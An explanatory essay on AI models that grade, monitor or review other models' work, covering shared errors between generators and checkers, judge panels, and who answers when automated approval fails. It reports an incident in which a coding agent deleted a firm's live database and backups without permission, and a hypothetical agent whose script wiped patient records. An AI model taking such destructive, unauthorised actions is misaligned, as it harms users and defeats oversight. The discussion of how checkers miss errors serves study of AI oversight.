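# When AI models check AI models: shared errors and who answers for the result

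## What it means for one model to check another, and what accountability means

Automated checking here means that one AI model judges the work of another. The models are language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, including computer code. An agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run programs or send requests to other services. Companies use models to grade other models' answers, monitor agents as they act, and approve code before customers depend on it. Often no person looks at the individual result. People who worry about this practice tend to ask together how often bad work gets through and who has to answer for it when it does.

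### A change to a customer database

In a hypothetical case, a small company sells appointment software to dental clinics. The clinics complain about duplicate patient records, and an engineer asks a coding agent to remove them. The agent writes a script that treats two records as duplicates when they share a surname and a phone number, and deletes one of them. It also writes tests, which the script passes. A second model reviews the change, requests better logging, and approves the change once the logging is added. A third model, which controls releases, confirms that the tests passed and the review is complete, then lets the script run on the live database. Overnight the script deletes the records of several thousand patients, most of whom share a surname and phone number with a parent or child. The clinics notice after nine days, but the company keeps backups for only seven, so it can't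 restore the records from them.

The coding agent is the generator, the model whose answer, action or code is being checked. The second and third models are checkers, and each issues a verdict to accept or reject the work, sometimes with a score or comments. Here both checkers made a false acceptance, which means they passed harmful work. Blocking a script that was fine would have been the opposite mistake, a false rejection.

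A checker's false acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of approved changes that are harmful. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are harmful, and a checker passes 10 of those 50 and blocks 38 of the 950 sound ones. Its false acceptance rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and its false rejection rate is 38 out of 950, or 4%. Yet only about 1% of the changes it approves are harmful (10 out of 922). A vendor could truthfully quote the 1% figure, and a buyer might never learn that the checker misses a fifth of the harmful changes.

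Checkers come in three kinds. A judge scores or compares finished answers; the vendor of the coding agent might have used one to grade the agent's work during training. A monitor watches an agent's actions and can block or flag them, as the release model does in the example. A verifier agent belongs to a team of agents and accepts or rejects another agent's work, roughly as the reviewing model does.

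Somebody decides how strict a checker should be. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explained how OpenAI made that decision for the code reviewer it trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. They wanted the reviewer to make only worthwhile comments. A comment's worth is the probability that it is correct times the loss it prevents, minus the effort a person spends verifying it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. They knowingly gave up some recall (the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds) because developers bypass a noisy tool. For automated checks during training, they did the reverse and tolerated false alarms. Both choices are sensible, but the first means that a deployed reviewer misses some bugs because people preferred a quieter tool, and someone might one day have to defend that decision.

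Real pipelines already resemble the dental one. In *Harness engineering*, Ryan Lopopolo (2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote each change, reviewed it, requested further reviews from other agents, and revised until all of them approved. People could review changes but did not have to, and the agents often merged their own work into the product. Engineers still set the priorities and validated outcomes, and the agents were meant to escalate cases that called for human judgment. Lopopolo defends the light checks by arguing that in such a system "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and adds that the same policy would be irresponsible at low throughput. This argument works for a broken menu in an internal tool but not for the clinics, because no later correction can restore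 a record that has dropped out of the backups.

### Why the practice spread

The first reason is volume. Lopopolo's team merged roughly 1,500 changes, at 3.5 per engineer per day, or more than two thousand lines per engineer per day. Few people can read unfamiliar code carefully at that rate. Lopopolo names human time and attention as the fixed constraint, and the team responded by moving almost all review to agents. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

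The second reason is that checking a change can take less computation than writing one. A model often has to search widely to write a correct change, but to show that a change is wrong it may need only one good guess about where the fault lies and a test of that guess. Trębacz and colleagues measured this by giving their reviewer different amounts of computation and counting how many known bugs it found. With a small fraction of the generator's budget, it still found a large share of the serious ones. However, the test contained only bugs that people had already confirmed, so the results don't include any that both the reviewer and the people missed. Performance also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code when the researchers cut the budget, which is a drawback for a tool used mainly to check models.

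The same team reports that authors changed their code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes that Codex wrote, against 53% for changes that people wrote, and concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. That seems fair for the comments the reviewer made, but neither figure reflects bugs it didn't comment on. The team concedes that it has no clean direct measure of whether the model avoids its own checks, which matters because the generator and reviewer are the same underlying model. It also warns that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

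An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that colleagues had come to rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". One anonymous remark is weak evidence about a company that large, but it fits what one would expect when a second reading takes an hour and getting the machine's approval takes almost no time.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call the checking of one model by another a default tool for AI oversight. They list its uses as grading benchmarks, filtering training data, supplying the reward signal in training, and monitoring deployed models. These uses all depend on the assumption that the checker and the generator fail differently. Gorbett and colleagues say that hardly anyone tests this assumption.

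### Accountability as a relationship

In ordinary use, "accountable" can mean open, fair, well run or simply good. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower sense, which much of the later work on algorithms adopted. He treats accountability as a relationship in which one party, the actor, owes another, the forum, an explanation and justification of its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may then face consequences. The actor can be an individual or an organisation. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

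In the dental example, the software company is the obvious actor, and the clinics, a data protection authority or a court could each be the forum. The company would have to explain why it let a script delete records that could not be restored. The forum could question it about the seven-day backups, find the explanation inadequate, and cancel a contract or impose a fine. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standard for judging conduct as a separate element. This is useful because the strength of "the models approved it" as a defence depends on what the company had promised to check.

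For Bovens, an actor is accountable only if it could face consequences, whether or not it ever does. Without that possibility, the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as damage to a reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them.

An incident from April 2026 shows why the possibility of consequences matters to accountability. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small firm making software for car rental companies, deleted the firm's live database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had guessed, acted without permission and run a command it did not understand. The reply has the form of a rather frank account, but no forum could attach any consequence to it. Crane consulted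 lawyers and rebuilt bookings from payment records, and Railway later said it had restored the data.

Transparency and control both fall outside the definition. Transparency gives a forum material to examine, but the company could publish every log from all three models and still owe nobody an answer. Control is broader than accountability because it includes any means of directing conduct in advance, and the release model is a control of this sort. The reviewing model is harder to classify. Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences, and a reviewer that demands better logging and can block a change does something like questioning and judging. But if the reviewer wrongly approves a change, the clinics need someone with a duty to explain the approval, and the reviewing model's role gives it no duty to them.

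Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, which arises when too many people have contributed to a decision. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, every member equally, or each member in proportion to what they did. The last option is the fairest and the hardest to carry out. In the dental company, the engineer wrote a one-sentence instruction, a colleague set the backup period years ago, and a third person switched on automatic release. Treating the company itself as the actor means the clinics don't have to work out who was responsible for what before anyone will talk to them.

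### Cause, liability and accuracy

Someone can be accountable for a harm they did not cause. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that a society may hold someone accountable for other reasons, such as their wealth, their position in a hierarchy or their ability to give an explanation. They also say that being to blame is nearly always enough to make someone accountable. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the introduction to a scholarly book, cites a similar formulation by Olsen, in which accountability involves establishing facts and causes, applying standards to the conduct, and building the capacity to sanction it.

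It can be clear who must answer for a failure even while its cause is disputed. In another article from March 2026, Fortune (2026) covered outages at Amazon's retail site. The Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents. Amazon replied that just one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It said the cause was an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The cause might therefore be the wiki, the agent, the engineer or the policy of encouraging such tools, but in each case a customer with a failed order would look to Amazon for an answer.

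Accountability also differs from legal liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers often conflate responsibility with liability, which chiefly concerns who must by law compensate for a harm. If the dental company paid the clinics through its insurer but admitted and explained nothing, it would meet its liability without giving an account. Accountability can also exist without liability. In many countries an ombudsman has no formal power to sanction an agency but can question it, criticise it in public and often secure redress, and Bovens worded the definition to include such cases.

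Accountability also differs from accuracy, and this distinction is the easiest to miss when discussing checkers. Accuracy is how well a checker finds errors, while accountability depends on whether somebody has to answer for them. If the dental company bought a reviewer that missed half as many harmful changes, about half as many patients would lose their records, but those patients would be no better able to hold anyone to account. A company can also be fully answerable for a checker that hardly works. The two do affect each other. Bovens observes that actors who expect a bad judgment adjust their conduct beforehand, so a company that knows it will have to explain its release rules has a reason to test them.

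### Two claims

The first claim is that checkers share errors with generators. In the example, the coding agent treated a common surname and phone number as proof of duplication, and the reviewing model did not flag that assumption. Gorbett and colleagues call the basic case false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim, so no disagreement between them reveals the mistake. Researchers can measure how often this happens, and how far it exceeds chance (the error correlation), by comparing the models' verdicts with ground truth, meaning the correct verdict from a source other than the models under test.

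The second claim is that a pipeline with no accountable party has problems that better accuracy would not fix. Nobody has to give the injured person a reason or hear an objection, and no particular person has to change the rule that let the error through. Either claim could be true without the other. Models might make quite different mistakes while nobody answers for the ones that go undetected, or a company might answer for every error while its checkers all miss the same ones.

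The second claim is disputed in more than one way. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, agrees that people too often cannot question or sanction today's AI, but looks for ways to make AI itself accountable to those it affects. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) likewise treats answerability and record-keeping as norms that designers could express formally for systems of many agents. If such projects succeed, the missing party might be a better-designed agent. Cooper and colleagues look instead to the people and institutions around the system. They think it is possible to weaken four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996, all of which the dental company could use to avoid blame: responsibility spread across many people, the excuse that bugs are inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

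Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, reply that some arrangements contain no actor able to answer for the result, so no effort within them can produce accountability. They drew 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and detected 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. These counts deserve some caution because the literature search required a form of the word "unaccountable", which tilts the sample, and the OpenClaw assessment rests on three public sources. They also accept that people can change the arrangement. If the dental company appointed a director with authority over releases and a duty to answer to the clinics, Cooper and colleagues could call this weakening a barrier, while Nguyen and colleagues could call it a new configuration. The choice of description may not matter much.

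If checkers passed only one harmful change in ten million, it would probably matter little that nobody answered for minor, reversible mistakes. This more direct objection to the need for accountability is less convincing for lost patient records, partly because the clinics would have to take that figure on trust unless somebody had a duty to show them where it came from.

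## How much a second model adds when both make the same mistakes

A checker can be accurate in general and still miss many of the generator's mistakes. The reviewing model in the dental example might reject nearly every bad script an outsider could write for it, but that would not help the clinics if it shared the coding agent's assumption about surnames and phone numbers. Working out what a second model adds requires knowing how often each model errs and how much their errors overlap.

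### False agreement between two models

Gorbett and colleagues start with the simplest case, where two models separately judge the same fixed claims. (They warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges text that the other wrote.) For each false claim, E₁ is 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if it rejects it, and E₂ records the second model's judgment in the same way. Over all the false claims, the average of E₁ is the first model's error rate, p₁, and the average of E₂ is the second's, p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA.

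The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here comes to FA − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, ρ. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so rearranging gives:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁)) · √(p₂(1−p₂))

If two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ made mistakes independently, they would both be wrong in a fraction p₁p₂ of cases. Any overlap beyond that comes from the correlation between their errors. False agreement cannot exceed min(p₁, p₂), because two models cannot err together more often than the more accurate one errs.

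Suppose a generator accepts 10% of false claims and a checker accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the generator accepts 100. The number of those 100 that the checker also accepts depends on ρ, the correlation between the two models' errors.

| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Checker's false acceptance rate on the generator's 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 in 1,000 (0.5%) | 5% |
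| 0.28 | 23 in 1,000 (2.3%) | 23% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 in 1,000 (5%) | 50% |

The middle value, 0.28, is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for one type of checker. The correlation cannot reach 1 in this example because the generator makes some errors that the checker doesn't. In every row the checker accepts only 5% of all false claims, but in the last row it accepts half of the generator's errors.

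A less similar checker is not necessarily better. If a company replaced this checker with one whose errors were almost unrelated to the generator's (ρ = 0.05) but which accepted 20% of false claims, false agreement would rise slightly, from 2.3% to 2.6%.

### The precedent: 27 programs for one problem

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs the versions in parallel and uses the majority output. Proponents assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

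In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworked the figures.

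About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a line, considered only one of the two angles at which this happens (zero and 180 degrees). Several people had misunderstood the same piece of mathematics, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake.

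Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original conclusion was fairly modest. They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they thought that voting among more versions might still reach a required reliability. They objected to calculating that reliability as if the versions failed independently.

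In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case test. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs, across vendors and programming languages, computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

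Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of programs and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 11,844 of the 17,296 trios never failed. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. The 5,452 trios that failed averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. They probably failed on much the same inputs, where at least two of the three programs had the same fault, so voting could not help.

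### Wrong answers that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in over 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a set of job applications. On the leaderboards, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The 71 models on the Helm leaderboard did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

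Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong options tempt almost anyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models on legal questions, found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and attributes this partly to attractive wrong options. That explanation doesn't make a checker more reliable, because an option that attracts the generator is likely to attract the checker too.

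Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect judging by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. This can happen even if the judge doesn't prefer its own writing, which is a separate bias.

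Simple agreement between two models is hard to interpret, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3% (20% × 20% × ⅓), for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they agree on 78%, CAPA is (78 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.37. A value of zero means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. The full measure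 uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice, so two models that narrowly disagree still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands were more similar to each other. In another experiment, nine models judged free-text answers without an answer key, and each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged.

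The overlap persists in newer, much stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer. The three judges chose correctly 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

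So far, the gain in accuracy from using better models as judges has outweighed the rise in correlation between their errors. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the formula for false agreement puts two of the three strong judges in error together on about 4.8% of pairs. Hossain and colleagues also tested five much smaller judges, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.20 but which were wrong 34% of the time. Two of those would err together on about 16% of pairs. The value of a second opinion is still disappointing, because when one strong judge is wrong, another agrees with it roughly 60% of the time and so exposes only about 40% of its errors.

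### Pairing different families, and looking for contradictions

People often try to avoid shared errors by pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. They took each model's verdict both from its text output and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise true claims from the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

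The gain is small because the correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement in these data. The other half is the overlap that the two error rates would produce by chance, which changing families does not reduce. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so a company would learn much more by measuring the pair it plans to use than by following a rule about families. Accuracy also explains why probes produced less false agreement than text outputs (9.1% against 13.3%). The probes made fewer errors, although those errors were at least as correlated as the ones in the text outputs.

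All these measurements need ground truth, which a working pipeline usually lacks. A contradiction check can detect some shared errors without it. For example, exactly one of the claims "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and a program can establish this without knowing any arithmetic. But if both models accept the first claim and reject the second, they are both wrong and their answers are still consistent, so the check can't distinguish this from agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues call this kind of error a shared flip.

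In the researchers' illustration, two models judge 100 such pairs, each with one true and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check catches these 6 but misses the 4 shared flips, where both models reject the true claim, so it gives only a minimum for false agreement. On real datasets, the check caught 30% to 78% of the false agreements for text outputs and 5% to 77% for probes, after the researchers corrected for some models' tendency to answer yes.

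The check is weakest on the models that people would most want to use. A model trained to answer pairs of opposite statements consistently rarely contradicts itself, so nearly all its remaining errors are flips, where it gets both statements wrong. The check would probably have found nothing in the dental pipeline either, because a reviewer that mistakes a mother and her son for one person can accept "these two records belong to one patient" and reject "these two records belong to different patients" without contradicting itself.

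Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which of the claims that both models accepted were false. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on and about 0.65 on new datasets. That is good enough to help a person decide which claims to check first, but not to justify accepting the rest unchecked.

### How many votes a panel is worth

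If one extra model adds little, a company might ask nine models and take the majority answer. The usual justification is the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result. If every voter is right more often than not, and all vote independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

Correlated errors shrink the panel. Suppose k judges have the same error rate and every pair of them has error correlation ρ. If the judges were independent, the variance of their average error would be one judge's variance divided by k. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (k−1)ρ, because each judge's error also moves with the errors of the other k − 1. The average then varies as much as it would for a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is the effective number of votes:

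effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

As k grows, the top and bottom of this fraction grow in proportion, so its value levels off at 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.25, a panel of any size is worth at most four independent votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. Five judges were worth 90% as much as all nine.

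The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli simulated independent votes based on each judge's pattern of errors, allowing for three levels of difficulty, and the simulated panel was right on about 94%. All nine actual judges were wrong on 51 items, but the simulation predicted fewer than one such item. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

People disagreed about many of these sentences, so part of the result probably comes from counting defensible readings as errors. But a similar pattern appeared on 1,000 answer pairs with fixed correct choices, where the panel was worth 1.99 votes and scored 92.7%, against 99.5% expected. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering did not help, and on the sentence task it raised the correlation to 0.46.

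Kohli estimates that human annotators would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the study's three datasets of sentences, roughly twice as many as the models. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the paper. The data did not track the same ten people across items, so Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the hundred collected for it. The estimate therefore misses any tendency of particular annotators to make the same mistakes. The ground truth also came from the same pool of labels. People's errors may well overlap less than models' errors on this task, but the figures don't show how much less.

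The effective number of votes has a limitation of its own, which is that it depends only on correlations between pairs. Imagine three models, A, B and C, that answer four questions and get two wrong each. Their errors could fall in either of these ways:

| Pattern of errors | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Majority is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common blind spot | A, B, C wrong | A wrong | B wrong | C wrong | 3 of 4 |
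| Overlap in pairs | A, B wrong | A, C wrong | B, C wrong | none wrong | 1 of 4 |

Under both patterns, each pair of models shares exactly one error, as chance predicts, so every correlation is zero. But a majority vote does far better when all the models share the same error than when each pair shares a different one. A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, would do better when the errors overlap only in pairs, because at least one model then answers each question correctly.

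Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models in a group of three or more fail at once. That rate caps the accuracy of any system that submits one of the models' answers. If every model is wrong on a fraction β of the questions, the system can be right on at most 1 − β of them, however it chooses. Chen ran 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. The measured rate rests on only 17 problems, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction.

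### Sampling more answers, or checking each one more often

Developers also use checkers to choose among answers. The generator produces many candidates for the same task, and the system submits one that the checker accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out how far this can go. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, τ the probability that the checker accepts a correct one, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1−p). If the system draws N independent candidates and submits a random one of those that the checker accepts, it succeeds with probability:

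(a/s) · (1 − (1−s)^N)

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a/s is the precision, which is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Drawing more candidates does not change this ratio, so the chance of success cannot exceed it.

Suppose half of the candidates are correct, and the checker accepts 80% of correct ones and 35% of wrong ones. The success rate then has a limit of 0.4/0.575, or 69.6%, however many candidates are generated. It is 40% with one candidate, 68.6% with five, and 69.6% with a thousand. Yet five candidates have a 97% chance of including at least one correct one. On a harder task where only 5% of candidates are correct, the limit with the same checker is 11%. This method therefore helps least where the generator is weakest. Majority voting can have a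 similar limit. In Iyengar's data, a small Llama model eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most frequent answer was right on only about 43%.

Checking each candidate several times and taking the majority verdict can make matters worse. Iyengar gives the exact condition under which it does, and the same numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a checker accepts 35% of wrong answers because half of them are plausible and each call accepts those 70% of the time, while no call accepts the other half. Each call accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, as before. The calls could go to one checker or to many that accept the same wrong answers.

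| Calls per answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 69.6% |
| 9 | 98% | 45% | 68.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 50% | 66.7% |

If a checker is more likely than not to accept an answer on a single call, a majority vote over very many calls is virtually certain to accept it. For a plausible wrong answer, the chance of acceptance rises from 70% to nearly 100%. The vote also stops rejecting correct answers, but it multiplies the acceptance rate by 1.43 for wrong answers and by only 1.25 for correct ones. Precision falls whenever the factor for wrong answers is larger.

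Iyengar then looked at the verdicts of eight real judges. A third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems got past at least six of the eight. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, which satisfies the condition, although average precision per problem hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the final success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. In these data, the extra calls were mostly a waste of money for mathematics but worth having for science. A company would need labelled examples to tell which case it was in.

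### Why errors overlap, and when a mixed panel is worth having

Nobody has fully explained why models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues ran a regression to see which features of two models predicted shared wrong answers. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. Accuracy still predicted agreement after they accounted for both. The features in the regression explained between a third and three fifths of the variation, depending on the dataset.

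Models from different companies can also make highly correlated errors. The three most correlated pairs among Kohli's judges each combined models from two companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Goel and colleagues found that the rise in similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and they doubt that an unusual architecture would be enough to reverse it. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by giving three small models further training on human preferences. The correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this kind of training does not by itself explain the high values among the strongest models.

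Shared training data may also cause some of the overlap in errors, but none of these comparisons measures its effect. Some of the overlap surely comes from the tasks themselves, since Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes with angles without having learned from the same huge body of text.

Most of this evidence does not refute the case for a mixed panel. Kohli's nine judges scored 72.0% together, while the average judge scored 67.5%. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on that dataset and beat it on another, by 84.2% to 77.7%. But a company can identify its best judge only if it has known correct answers to test the judges on, and a panel protects it against picking a bad one. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a product-labelling system for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every one of its members, even though it was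 worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Model family made more difference in that study, with an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones can improve its accuracy, but a smaller panel of the best models may do better still. Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six strong ones, which raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83 because the two groups shared very few errors. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for the six strong judges and 93.3% for the three best. On a set of safety questions, where the strong judges were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, the mixed panel did better than every other group. In the Colombian law test, the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions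 at least one model was right. A panel seems to be worthwhile when its members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, and both conditions need to be measured.

The measurement can be small, since Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 labelled items. A company could give its generator and its checker a few hundred changes with known faults, count the ones that both accept, and put the results into the formula for false agreement. It would have to repeat this whenever it changed the generator, because a better model's mistakes can be harder to catch. Iyengar reports that one fixed set of programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A company can compensate by raising the pass mark if its checker gives scores, but not if it uses tests that only pass or fail.

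## Models that grade other models' answers

A judge is the simplest kind of checker, because it reads a finished answer and returns a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chatbots on requests with no single right answer, such as writing a travel blog post. Human ratings were slow and expensive to collect, so they had GPT-4 rate the answers. GPT-4's preferences matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

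### How a judge produces a score

Zheng and colleagues described three ways to set up a judge. It can compare two answers to a question and pick the better one or declare a tie. It can score a single answer. In some cases it can also read a reference answer that shows a correct solution. Comparing pairs picks up small differences but requires many comparisons, since 100 models form 4,950 pairs per question. Single scores require fewer judgments but can shift when the judge model changes. Many judges now also read a rubric, a list of criteria such as "warns the user to make a backup first", and return a verdict on each one.

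A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, including each possible score, but a standard judge reports only the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. It reports 7 for both, although the probability-weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.6. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a standard judge produced ties in 27% of comparisons between attempts at difficult computing tasks. When they averaged over 20 possible scores, the judge ranked a successful attempt above a failed one in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%.

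Developers use the verdicts to compare models, and these comparisons can inform decisions about which model to release or buy. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that the verdicts also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that adjusts a model to earn higher scores. A judge that overrates long answers may put the wrong model at the top of a benchmark. When its verdicts are used as the reward, the generator also learns to write long answers. If the vendor in the dental example trained its coding agent with a judge that gave high marks to tidy scripts with passing tests, the agent would have learned to write those, whether or not the scripts identified duplicates correctly.

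Zheng and colleagues used general chatbots as judges, but developers now often prefer smaller models trained specifically to judge. According to Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, these models perform better for their size and are less prone to the common biases.

### Order and length

Zheng and colleagues tested for order effects by generating two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and showing them to a judge model in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time. Claude-v1 did so only 24% of the time, mostly because it chose whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. One remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only when both verdicts agree.

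To test whether the models favored longer answers, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the rewording in front of the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

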